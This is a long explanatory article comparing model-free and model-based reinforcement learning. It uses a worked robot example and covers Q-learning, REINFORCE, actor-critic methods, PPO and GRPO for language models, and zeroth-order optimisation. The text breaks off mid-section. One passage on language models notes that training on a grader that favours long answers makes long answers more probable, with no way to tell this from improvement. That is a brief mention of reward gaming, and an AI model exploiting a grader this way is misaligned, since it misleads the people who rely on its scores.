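# Model-free and model-based reinforcement learning: what an agent knows about its environment and why it matters for safety

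## The agent, its environment and what counts as a model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, using numerical rewards as feedback. The program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment, which might be a game board, a warehouse floor, a power grid or a person typing into a chat window. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a reward. Over many exchanges, the agent should learn to choose actions that bring more reward. Engineers have used the method to build game-playing programs and robot controllers, and AI companies use it to fine-tune large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

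Reinforcement learning algorithms fall into two families. Model-free algorithms learn from experience which actions bring more reward, without estimating how the environment responds to actions. Model-based algorithms start with a description of those responses, or learn one, and use it to predict what an action would lead to. The difference affects how much experience an agent needs, which accidents it can foresee and what people can check about the agent. The two families are easy to confuse because "model" and "black box" each have several meanings in the literature.

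### The Markov decision process

Both families share one mathematical description of the task, the Markov decision process. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, build it from six parts:

- a set of states s, the situations the agent may be in;
- a set of actions a;
- a transition function P(s'|s,a), the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s;
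- a reward function R(s,a,s'), the number the agent receives for that step;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count;
- a probability distribution over starting states.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Meeting this condition is mostly up to whoever defines the states. If a robot's motor overheats after a long climb, the state has to include the motor's temperature. Otherwise, the same action in what looks like the same state will turn out differently for reasons that P leaves out. Often the agent receives only part of the state, such as a camera image. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats this as the general case, in which the agent chooses its actions based on the whole history of what it has observed and done.

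A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and it may involve chance. Following a policy from a starting state to the end produces an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later ones discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as the same reward received immediately. Discounting is partly a technical convenience. As Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, it keeps the return finite in a process that never ends, whereas a task with a fixed number of steps needs no discount.

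The value function V(s) is the return to expect from state s under a given policy. Q(s,a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together, with a sum over all possible next states s':

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) × [R(s,a,s') + γV(s')]

Anyone who has P and R can compute the value of every state by working backwards from the end of an episode, where no reward remains. Picking the action with the highest Q at each step of that calculation gives an optimal policy. The agent usually lacks P, so it has to learn.

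### The stairs and the corridor

A robot stands at a start point and has to reach its charger. It can take the stairs or the corridor. The stairs lead to a landing. From there the robot reaches the charger with probability 0.9, for a reward of 10, or falls with probability 0.1, for a reward of −100 and the end of the episode. The corridor leads to a hall, and from the hall the robot is certain to reach the charger, for a reward of 6. Getting to the landing or the hall earns nothing in itself. With no discounting (γ = 1), the values are:

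V(landing) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = 9 − 10 = −1

V(hall) = 1 × 6 = 6

So Q(start, stairs) is −1, Q(start, corridor) is 6, and the robot should take the corridor. The stairs would be the better choice only if the chance of a fall were below about 3.6 per cent. Yet on nine trips out of ten the stairs give a higher return than the corridor ever does, and a robot that climbs them five times has a 59 per cent chance of not falling at all.

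A model-free agent that learns values would end up with those two numbers for the start point, −1 and 6, and with values for the landing and the hall. A model-free agent that learns a policy directly might keep only the rule "at the start, take the corridor". Neither the values nor the rule represents the fall. The −1 would be the same if the stairs led to a certain penalty of 1, or to an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 12.

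A model-based agent would store the three rewards and the layout: the stairs lead to the landing, the corridor leads to the hall, the landing leads to the charger with probability 0.9 and to a fall with probability 0.1, and the hall always leads to the charger. It would calculate −1 and 6 from these. This record holds more information than a table of Q and is much bigger. For a task with 1,000 states and 10 actions, a full table of Q has 10,000 entries, and a full table of transition probabilities has 10 million.

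### What counts as a model

A world model is an estimate of the transition function, and often of the rewards, that can predict the results of actions. Given a state and an action, it returns either the probabilities of the possible next states or a single next state drawn at random according to those probabilities. Course slides from McGill University, based on the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, call the first kind a distribution model and the second a sample model. For the landing, a distribution model returns "charger 0.9, fall 0.1", while a sample model returns "charger" on about nine calls in ten and "fall" on the rest.

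*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) centres its definition of a model on a further condition, that one can query it at any state and action, in any order. In the building, a robot that has taken the stairs can't see what would have happened on that trip if it had taken the corridor. With a model, it can simulate the trip again from the start, take the corridor instead, and compare the results. This makes planning possible, which means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the consequences of several. The model may be programmed or learned. Strictly, it includes the reward function, but most research focuses on transitions, because a reward is only one more number to predict.

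Some researchers use the term more broadly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is, and argues that understanding the present situation should come before predicting the next one. Zhu's definition covers any learned representation that captures some of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, including video predictors that don't take actions as input. Such a predictor, trained on film of robots that always turn into the corridor, could forecast the corridor very well but would not help an agent decide about the stairs. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the term to predictions that depend on the agent's action. This narrow sense is the useful one for comparing model-free with model-based learning. Zhu observes that even a policy can count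 as implicitly containing a model of the world, and under a definition that broad, hardly any agents would be model-free.

Four neighbouring things are not world models in this sense.

A state representation describes how things are now, such as "on the landing, battery at 40 per cent". A world model takes a state representation as input and predicts how it will change, so a state representation without a predictor is not a world model. In many modern systems, the representation is a learned list of numbers that summarises what the agent has observed in compressed form. It need not match the true state item by item.

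A value function concerns the future but summarizes it in one number. Wang and colleagues do not count a value estimate as a model if it comes without transitions that a planner could step through. This distinction concerns what the function is for and leaves open what a network may learn while learning to compute it. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) argue in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* that a value network can come to hold a good deal of information about its environment.

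The simulator is the hardest to place because the same program can fill two roles. *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks* (2026) puts the simulator inside the environment, where it imitates a real process and the agent acts on it as it would on the real thing. An agent can take billions of simulated steps this way and still be model-free. If the agent instead runs the program to try out several options before choosing one, the program is its model. A world model can also be much simpler than a full simulator and predict only the few quantities that matter for the decision.

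In everyday talk about AI, a "model" is a trained system, as in "language model". "Model-free" does not mean "without a neural network", so a language model can be trained with a model-free algorithm. As Wang and colleagues point out, a world model must predict what actions will do, not just produce text or images well.

### Four levels of access to an environment

What an agent can learn about P depends on what access it has to the environment. Moerland and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access that occur in practice, and Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, distinguish five. Four levels are enough to separate the main cases.

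| Access | What the agent can obtain | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Known equations | The exact probability of every next state, for any state and action | A floor plan with 0.9 and 0.1 marked on it |
| Simulator that one can reset to any state | A sampled next state, for any state and action | A program that can place the robot on the landing a thousand times |
| Live interaction only | The result of the action just taken, in the state the agent is actually in | The building itself |
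| Fixed log of past data | Recorded steps, under whatever policy was in use at the time | Records of last month's trips |

If the equations that govern an environment are known, an agent can work out what to do by computation, without any experience of it. For example, AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games such as chess and Go, plans with the rules of the game as its model and learns only its policy and values.

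Theoretical work confusingly calls the resettable simulator a "generative model". Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes it from a weaker version, the local simulator, which can be reset only to states that an earlier run has reached. A local simulator of the building could not start a run on the landing until the simulated robot had climbed the stairs once. Local simulators are easy to provide because, as *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) notes, most simulators can be reset this way by saving their state and reloading it later.

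Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume live interaction, generally with a fresh start after each episode. Chen, Verma and colleagues treat the case without fresh starts separately, as one in which the agent "only lives once". A robot that breaks when it falls is an example. Zhu similarly points out that many physical settings cannot be returned to identical starting conditions, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

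An agent that learns from a fixed log can't even choose its actions. It has to learn from steps that another policy chose, and the log may cover the useful alternatives badly or not at all. If every trip last month went by the corridor, the agent can't learn the 0.1 from the records, however much computation it uses.

Each level can stand in for the ones below it in the table. Equations can generate samples, a simulator can be run forwards as though it were the real building, and an agent in the building can keep a log. Lower levels can't fully replace higher ones, because samples give only an estimate of the probabilities behind them. Moerland and colleagues add that explicit probabilities are usually the hardest kind of access to get, while any agent acting in the world already has live interaction.

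### Two kinds of black box

The environment is a black box to an agent that interacts with it live or learns from a fixed log. The agent has a record of the environment's inputs and outputs, but it has no access to P and cannot choose the state in which to run its next test.

People also call simulators black boxes. *ASBI* (2025), a method for tuning robot simulators, treats them as black boxes because users can run them without understanding the equations inside. That describes the code fairly, but a simulator that can be reset to any state is not very opaque for planning, because its risks can be estimated by repeated trials. If the robot is placed on the landing 10,000 times, the share of falls will almost always be within one percentage point of the true 10 per cent risk.

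An agent in a black-box environment is not necessarily model-free. Chen, Verma and colleagues report a division, which they trace to Sutton and Barto, in which learning is model-based if the probabilities are known and model-free if the agent learns from samples. This confuses the information an agent can get with how the agent uses it. Suppose two robots are in a building that is unfamiliar to both. One may tally where each action leads and so build its own estimate of P, which makes it model-based. The other may keep only a running estimate of what each action is worth, which makes it model-free. Conversely, one can write down every rule of a game and then train a model-free agent on it. Black-box environments and model-free agents often occur together for a practical reason. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026) explains that, in laboratory work, a model-free method can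 start on an experiment whose inner workings nobody has described.

"Black box" can also describe an agent whose workings cannot be seen from outside. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses "black-box agents" for agents whose handling of memory and context is hidden from the training software, which records only their requests. *Medical world models* (2026) notes that a model-free policy need not offer a predicted future for a person to inspect, which is closer to what would concern a doctor or a regulator.

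How well an agent knows its environment and how well people can understand the agent vary independently. The rule "at the start, take the corridor" is easy to understand, even in a building where nobody has measured the risk on the stairs. The rules of chess fit on a page, but the reasons for a move by a large neural network trained to play it may still be very hard for anyone to recover.

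## Learning without a model: values and policies from rewards

A model-free agent can learn what its actions are worth (their values), a rule for choosing them (a policy), or both. The classic algorithms are Q-learning for learning values and REINFORCE for learning a policy directly. The reinforcement learning methods that AI companies use on language models are closely related to REINFORCE.

### Q-learning

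Christopher Watkins proposed Q-learning in a 1989 doctoral thesis. As Royal Holloway, University of London, describes it, the new idea was that an agent could learn optimal control directly, without modelling either the transition probabilities or the expected rewards. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s,a), for each action in each state. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, break the learning into steps, and at each one the agent does five things:

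1. It observes its current state s.
2. It picks an action a and performs it.
3. It observes the next state s'.
4. It receives a reward r.
5. It adjusts the table entry for s and a.

The adjustment is

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s,a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s',b)]

where the maximum runs over all actions b in the next state, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The entry moves a fraction α of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the best value the table currently holds for the next state. When the episode ends, no next state remains, and the target is the reward alone.

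The target replaces the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, which averages over all possible next states using P. The agent doesn't have P, but the environment picks each next state according to P, so a single observed step is a fair sample. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) states formally that, for any given table, the sampled target is an unbiased estimate of the full Bellman sum. On the landing, the robot receives 10 on about nine trips in ten and −100 on the rest. These rewards average about −1 over many trips, and the robot never needs to work out the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

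### Two safe trips and a fall

Suppose the robot starts with every value at 0, uses a step size of 0.5 and no discounting, and takes the stairs three times. It reaches the charger the first two times and falls the third. The landing has only one action, so it has one value.

| Trip | Outcome | Value of "stairs" at the start | Value of the landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | | 0 | 0 |
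| 1 | Charger, +10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Charger, +10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | Fall, −100 | 5 | −46.25 |

On the third trip, the robot steps onto the landing, whose value is still 7.5, and updates the value of the stairs to 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 5. Then it falls, and the landing's value drops to 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × (−100) = −46.25.

The table is now inconsistent. The stairs lead only to the landing and climbing them earns no reward, so the two values should be equal, but the stairs have a value of 5 and the landing has a value of −46.25. Back at the start, the robot compares the 5 with its value for the corridor. If it has never tried the corridor, that value is 0, and a robot that follows its table climbs the stairs again. Even five earlier trips through the corridor would have raised its value only to 4.875, still below 5. The value of the stairs falls only on the fourth climb, to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 ×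 (−46.25) = −20.625, and by then the robot is on the landing again, with the same 10 per cent chance of falling.

A robot that built a model from the same three trips would have counted two safe arrivals and one fall. It would estimate the risk of a fall at one in three and the landing's value at about −26.7, and it would immediately calculate the same value for the stairs. Three trips are too few to give a good estimate of the true value, −1, but the robot could act on this one without a fourth climb.

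Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof explains the lag exactly. They imagine a deck with one card for each step the agent has taken, with the newest on top. Each card shows a state, an action, a reward and a next state. To take an action, the player looks down the deck for the first card with that state and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state, and continues with only the cards underneath. On tails, the player keeps looking further down. The initial values are at the bottom. Watkins and Dayan prove that the agent's Q table always equals the best values obtainable in this game, and that the game's probabilities approach those of the real environment as the deck grows. In the robot's deck, the card for the fall lies above the card for the earlier climb. A player who chooses "stairs" at the start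 has therefore discarded the fall card before reaching the landing, and the remaining cards give 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.25 × 5 = 5.

The robot keeps only its table, with no record of individual experiences. An agent that stored its experiences and learned from them repeatedly, a technique called experience replay, would be somewhat closer to a model-based agent.

The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step size to shrink over time, though not too quickly. If the step size stayed at 0.5, the landing's value would never settle, because each new outcome would count for half of the estimate. It would fluctuate around −1 with a standard deviation of about 19. The proof also requires the values to be stored in a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Tables are impractical for most large problems, and Watkins had already shown that Q-learning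 may fail to converge with other representations. DeepMind nevertheless combined Q-learning with a deep neural network that learned to play Atari video games at an expert level.

The fall therefore changed only the robot's value for the landing, and the value at the start can change only when the robot makes the journey again. The values also combine facts about the building with the rewards, and the robot can't separate them afterwards. If someone padded the floor so that a fall gave a reward of −20 instead of −100, the stairs would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, more than the corridor's 6. A robot with a model could change one number and recalculate, but the Q-learning robot would have to climb the stairs many more times to find out. Chen and colleagues list among the main advantages of model-based methods that a learned model can often be used for new tasks without further interaction.

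### REINFORCE and the vanishing transition terms

REINFORCE keeps no values. It adjusts the policy directly, and the derivation shows why it can do without P.

Write the policy as π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. This probability depends on a list of adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. A rollout τ is a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, with return G(τ). The aim is to raise J, the average return over all the rollouts that the policy might produce:

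J = Σ Prob(τ) × G(τ)

The gradient ∇J says how J changes with each parameter, and so which way to move them. Only Prob(τ) depends on θ. Since the derivative of log x is 1/x, one can write ∇Prob(τ) as Prob(τ) × ∇log Prob(τ), and so

∇J = Σ Prob(τ) × ∇log Prob(τ) × G(τ)

This is again an average over rollouts, so the agent can estimate it by acting, without listing every possible rollout. What remains is ∇log Prob(τ). A rollout's probability is a product of the chance of its starting state, the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each transition. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

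log Prob(τ) = log Prob(s₀) + Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + Σ log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

Now differentiate by θ. The robot's parameters affect how often it takes the stairs, but they have no effect on how slippery the stairs are. The first and last terms don't contain θ, so their derivatives are zero, and only the policy's terms are left:

∇J = average of [ G(τ) × Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

The agent can compute everything in the brackets because it has observed the return and can differentiate its own policy. Ma explains in *Policy Gradient (REINFORCE)*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, that the agent must be able to sample from the transition probabilities and observe the rewards, but does not need a formula for either.

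Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability p that the robot takes the stairs at the start, through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and that p is initially 0.5. Then ∇log π is 0.5 for the stairs and −0.5 for the corridor. A safe climb gives a gradient estimate of 0.5 × 10 = 5, a fall gives 0.5 × (−100) = −50, and a trip through the corridor gives −0.5 × 6 = −3. Weighted by how often each happens, these estimates average −1.75, so θ should decrease and the robot should climb less often. Someone who knew P could get the same answer by differentiating J = 6 − 7p with respect to θ. The robot doesn't know P, so it has to estimate the gradient from actual trips, and it falls on an average of one climb in ten.

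Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced REINFORCE and suggested that "non-model-based" might describe it better than "simple". Williams describes it as measuring how variations in behaviour correlate with variations in performance, which makes it close to random search. Williams acknowledges that REINFORCE is generally slow even when it works, especially when a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, because it spreads the credit or blame evenly over all the preceding steps. One of its simplest forms can also settle permanently on the worse of two actions, although its average adjustment always points towards the better one.

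The samples also have to come from the current policy, since the formula averages over the rollouts that this policy produces. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a course chapter on policy optimisation, warns that, as a result, the "loss" programmers differentiate in their code has the right gradient at the current parameters but does not measure performance. They can keep lowering it on one batch of data while the policy gets worse. Q-learning has looser data requirements, since its steps can come in any order and need not form a continuous trajectory.

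### Baselines and critics

In the robot's test, the contributions were 5, −50 and −3, while the true gradient was −1.75. Contributions this noisy must be averaged over many rollouts to give a useful estimate of the gradient. There are two standard remedies.

One way to make the gradient estimate less noisy is to count only the rewards that come after an action, since the action can't have caused the earlier ones. Another is to subtract from the return a baseline that may depend on the state but not on the action. This doesn't change the average gradient, because the action probabilities sum to 1 and so the ∇log π terms average to zero. Ma gives an example in which the return is either 1,001 or 998 and ∇log π is z or −z, respectively. The two contributions are 1,001z and −998z, which nearly cancel. With a baseline of 1,000, they become z and 2z. Both pairs average 1.5z, but the second is far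 less noisy.

The usual baseline is the value function V(s). The agent has to learn it, typically by training a second neural network to predict the returns it observes. Actor-critic methods train this network, called the critic, together with the policy, called the actor. The advantage of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is the difference between the action's expected return and the value of the state.

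A critic can also evaluate an action before the episode ends, by comparing V(s) with r + γV(s'). At p = 0.5 the start is worth 2.5, halfway between −1 and 6. When the robot reaches the landing, an accurate critic scores the climb at −1 − 2.5 = −3.5, whether or not the robot then falls. When it reaches the hall, the critic scores the corridor at 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. Multiplied by 0.5 and −0.5 respectively, both give −1.75, so every trip now yields the exact gradient for the choice at the start. However, the critic must first learn that the landing is worth −1, which it can learn only from falls, and until then its errors distort the gradient.

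Actor-critic methods are still model-free. The critic predicts a return, and it has no output for what the next state will be.

### Language models

Companies commonly train language models with two such algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The policy is the language model. *Hista and Numca* (2026) describes the task as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). In this process, the reward comes only when the answer is finished, and there is no discounting.

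In each round of training, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of the better answers and lowers that of the worse ones. The grader may be a program that checks the solution to a maths problem, or a neural network trained to imitate human preferences. Engineers call such a network a "reward model", but it predicts scores, not transitions.

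PPO and GRPO differ mainly in the baseline. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) compares their formulas. PPO learns a value function, as an actor-critic method does, while GRPO avoids this by comparing several answers to the same prompt. In the formula given in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every answer gets 0 and the prompt provides no learning signal.

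GRPO typically applies the same number to every token of an answer, so a mistake halfway through a solution that ends up correct gets the same +1.73 as the good steps. Williams blamed this even spreading of credit for slow learning. PPO and GRPO both also limit how far a single update can move the policy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the purpose of this limit in PPO as letting the new policy deviate only slightly from the one that generated the answers.

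None of this involves learning to predict transitions, so the training is model-free. But the agent's situation is very different from the robot's, because when a language model only writes text, the next state is the old text plus the chosen token with probability 1. The transition terms in the REINFORCE derivation are therefore log 1 = 0 even before differentiation. *CPGD* (2025) describes an alternative formulation with essentially no transitions, in which the whole answer counts as one action and the episode then ends.

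When the environment is only text, the engineers know the transition function exactly and can restore any half-written answer. If the grader is a neural network they trained, they also have an estimate of the reward, which gives them everything a planner needs. A program could then try several continuations and keep the best before committing to a token. In their usual form, PPO and GRPO only sample answers and learn from the scores.

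The agent receives a number for each finished answer but doesn't know how the grader arrived at it. If the grader favours long answers, training makes long answers more probable, and the algorithm has no way to distinguish this from an improvement. Learning from rewards is also harder when the correct answer depends on chance. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* finds that GRPO makes language models overconfident on questions whose correct answer varies randomly, such as the outcome of an experiment.

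Tools add a second unknown, the transition function. When a language model searches the web, runs code or sends an email, it acts on the world outside its text, and nobody can write down a function for how that world will respond. Deleting an action from the transcript also doesn't undo its effects, such as the loss of an erased file. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) uses this interaction with an outside environment to distinguish newer "agentic" training from the older kind. *Agent-R1* (2025) treats each round of interaction as one transition, consisting of an observation, an action by the language model and an update of the environment. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) has the language model write out some reasoning before each action, after which the environment returns the next observation.

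The derivation still holds because the web server's probabilities, like those of the stairs, don't depend on the policy's parameters. The same algorithm can therefore train an agent that writes essays and one that operates a computer. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses only the final reward of each rollout in its training objective, even though the task has its own transition probabilities. A small language model simulates the tools, but the agent is still model-free because it doesn't use the simulation to compare options before it acts.

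### What the agent knows and what it lacks

A model-free agent observes the state, and a large neural network may process that observation in great detail. If the agent learns values, it can also predict how well things will go, but it does not separately predict what an action will cause. After thorough training, three versions of the robot would have the following information at the start point.

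| Question | Policy only | Values | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way is better? | Corridor | Corridor | Corridor, after calculation |
| What return do the stairs bring on average? | Not stored | −1 | −1, after calculation |
| How likely is a fall? | Not stored | Not stored | 0.1 |
| Which way is better if a fall costs only 20? | Needs new trips | Needs new trips | Stairs, after calculation |

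Definitions in the literature agree on this, though *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) adds a qualification by describing model-free algorithms as updating values or policies "without explicitly modeling the environment". The word "explicitly" allows for the possibility that a network may learn about its environment incidentally, or that a language model may already know about it from reading about the world before reinforcement learning begins.

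Theorists often prefer to classify algorithms by how much memory they need. Chen and colleagues follow the convention that an algorithm is model-free if it needs far less memory than a full record of the environment would take, however much experience it has had. Q-learning easily meets this condition. The version that Jin and colleagues analyse stores a table of values and a few whole numbers for each entry, which for long-lasting tasks with many states takes a tiny fraction of the memory a transition table would need. The test works less well for neural networks, because their size is fixed before training and is a poor guide to what they contain. The practical test for them is which outputs the training corrects. A model-free algorithm corrects action probabilities and predicted returns, and it never compares a predicted next state with the one that followed.

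## How far model-free learning is black-box optimisation

A model-free agent tries something, gets a number back and adjusts. Black-box optimisation similarly improves the input to a function by evaluating the function, without access to its formula or gradient. Some model-free algorithms are exactly black-box optimisation, but for others, especially Q-learning, that description leaves out most of what the algorithm does.

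### Finding a slope from values alone

A function's value at a point is zeroth-order information, and its gradient there is first-order information. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (Balduzzi and Ghifary, 2015) defines a zeroth-order black box as a function f that takes d numbers and returns a single number, where the user may request f(x) at any point x but not the gradient.

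The robot's average return is a function of this kind. A single parameter θ sets the probability p that the robot takes the stairs, and the average return is 6 − 7p. Someone who knows nothing about the building can still pick a θ, send the robot off and write down the return. The returns are noisy because each trip yields 10, −100 or 6, so it takes many trips to evaluate one θ well.

The usual way to find a slope from such answers is to take a short step in a random direction and see what changes. Suppose f is a cost, so that lower is better. Let u be the random direction and μ a small number, the smoothing radius. The random finite-difference estimate of the gradient is

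g = [f(θ + μu) − f(θ)] / μ × u

The fraction is the rate at which f changes along u, and multiplying by u turns that rate into a vector. When θ has many components, one estimate is nearly worthless because it probes only one of many directions. The average over many directions is much better, although strictly it is the gradient of F_μ, a blurred version of f. The value of F_μ at θ is the average of f over the cloud of points θ + μu, so a spike in f much narrower than the cloud barely shows up in F_μ.

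### The same number from two formulas

Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* that this procedure is REINFORCE applied to a task with one-step episodes. The agent's action is an entire parameter vector x, which it draws from a normal distribution centred on θ with standard deviation μ, and its loss is f(x).

Their first theorem shows that the agent's expected cost equals F_μ(θ). Drawing x from that distribution is the same as drawing a normal u and setting x = θ + μu, so the expected cost is the average of f(θ + μu) over u, which is how F_μ(θ) is defined. The argument works for any distribution of u that doesn't depend on θ.

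Their second theorem concerns the estimate. REINFORCE multiplies the cost, minus a baseline b, by the derivative of the log-probability of the action. For this normal distribution, the derivative is (x − θ)/μ², so the estimate is

(x − θ)/μ² × [f(x) − b]

Since x − θ = μu, the first factor is u/μ. Setting b = f(θ) then gives the finite-difference formula, term by term.

For example, suppose we are minimising F(θ) = (θ − 3)², with θ = 1, μ = 0.1 and u = 0.5. F is 4 at the current point and 1.95² = 3.8025 at the trial point, θ + μu = 1.05.

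Finite difference: (3.8025 − 4)/0.1 × 0.5 = −0.9875

REINFORCE: (1.05 − 1)/0.01 × (3.8025 − 4) = 5 × (−0.1975) = −0.9875

The true gradient is 2(θ − 3) = −4, so this single estimate is a long way off. For a general u, both formulas give −4u² + 0.1u³. Over normally distributed directions, u² averages 1 and u³ averages 0, so the estimates average exactly −4. (Blurring a quadratic only adds a constant, here 0.01, so the blurred and original functions have the same gradient. For other functions they would differ a little.)

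The f(θ) in the finite-difference formula therefore acts as a baseline. In this example, it leaves the average estimate at −4 and cuts the standard deviation from about 41 to about 6. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) gives an extreme case in which subtracting a million from every reward would make REINFORCE without a baseline about a million times slower, although the ranking of the options stays the same. Qiu and colleagues use the link to borrow two more techniques from reinforcement learning, a baseline averaged over recent evaluations and the reuse of old evaluations, which resembles experience replay. Their optimiser converged faster than the standard ones in their tests.

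If the directions come from a sphere or from the coordinate axes, the two estimates differ only by a scale factor, which the step size can absorb.

Recht had already obtained random search with finite differences by running REINFORCE with a distribution centred on the current parameters, so Qiu and colleagues overstate when they call the connection previously unrecognised. The newer part is their treatment of f(θ) as a REINFORCE baseline. The search method is much older. Recht traces it to Rastrigin, whose main example was balancing an inverted pendulum, which people would now call a reinforcement learning problem. Three other research communities later found the same algorithm independently.

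The theorems cover a task with one step and no states. They show that zeroth-order optimisation is a special case of reinforcement learning, but not the reverse. To treat the robot's task as a black box, one has to make f cover a whole trip, choosing θ, letting the robot go and recording only the total. That record leaves out the landing, the fall and the order in which things happened.

### What each algorithm takes from an episode

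An episode provides far more information than its total reward. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) treats the environment as an oracle that takes a policy from the algorithm and returns the full sequence of states, actions and rewards. Algorithms differ in how much of this information they use.

| Method | What it varies | What it uses from an episode | What else it relies on |
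|---|---|---|---|
| Pure random search | Policy parameters, drawn afresh each time | The return | Nothing |
| Evolution strategies | Policy parameters, near the current ones | The return | Similar parameters earn similar returns |
| Policy gradients | Actions | The return, the states and the actions | The derivative of the policy |
| Q-learning | Actions | Every state, action, reward and next state | The Bellman equation |
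| Model-based methods | Actions | The same, with each next state as something to predict | The transition function stays the same when the goal changes |

The most extreme form of pure random search ignores its results until it happens on a good policy. In *Policy Search in Continuous Action Domains*, Sigaud and Stulp (2018) call this "truly random search" and point out that it needs no assumptions about the function being optimised. Evolution strategies do learn from their results. They add random noise to the current parameters, test the noisy versions, and move the parameters towards the noise that scored well. This is the finite-difference procedure, though it has a different origin, and it assumes that the function is somewhat smooth.

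We can test how far an algorithm is a black-box optimiser by deleting everything from its data except pairs of parameters and returns. Random search and evolution strategies run as before, so they are fully black-box optimisers.

REINFORCE on the robot's actions can't run on such data, because it needs the states and actions to calculate ∇log π. Recht nevertheless counts policy gradients as derivative-free, since they use the reward only by evaluating it. *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) describes them as zeroth-order in the environment and first-order in the policy. The second description is more informative. If the robot chooses between stairs and corridor with a neural network of a million parameters, a search over parameters has a million directions to explore. A policy gradient method explores only the choice between two actions,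 and uses calculus to work out how each parameter affects that choice without making any trips.

Q-learning is even less like a black-box optimiser. Balduzzi and Ghifary note that the reward function can be queried as a black box, but the value function can't be queried at all because it is an expected sum of future rewards. Q-learning gets around this with the Bellman equation, using its own estimate of the next state's value in place of the rewards from the rest of the episode. This lets it combine pieces of experience from different episodes.

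Suppose the building also has a lift to the landing, and the robot has taken it often enough to have an accurate value of −1 for the landing. It has never climbed the stairs. With a step size of 1, a single climb gives the stairs their correct value, because the climb earns no reward and ends at the landing, which already has an accurate value. A black-box optimiser treats "take the lift" and "take the stairs" as two inputs with unrelated scores. The return from the stairs has a standard deviation of 33, so the optimiser would need about 1,090 climbs, with about 109 falls, to estimate the average return to within a standard error of 1.

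Q-learning does this without estimating the transition function. It assumes only that one exists, so that what follows the landing doesn't depend on how the robot got there. A model-based method makes the same assumption but gets more information from each step. Recht points out that if a state consists of d numbers, one step gives d equations for fitting a model but only one for fitting a value function. In an episode of 1,000 steps with 17 numbers per state, this gives 17,000 equations for the model and 1,000 for Q-learning. An evolution strategy gets one number from the whole episode. These counts exaggerate the gap, because successive states are correlated and much of what a model learns may be irrelevant to the task, but they do show that black-box methods discard much of the information in an episode.

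### Searching among parameters or among actions

Throwing information away is sometimes harmless, and it can even help. Vemula and colleagues compare two ways of exploring. An agent can perturb the policy's parameters and then act consistently for a whole episode, as in evolution strategies, or it can keep the parameters fixed and perturb its actions, as in policy gradients. They ask how many samples each needs before the expected squared length of the gradient falls to ε, meaning that the policy is close to a point where small changes no longer help. Their upper bounds grow as

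parameter space: d²/ε³

action space: p²H⁴/ε⁴

where d is the number of policy parameters, p here is the number of dimensions of an action, and H is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the first bound by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. Doubling the horizon multiplies the second by 16 and leaves the first unchanged.

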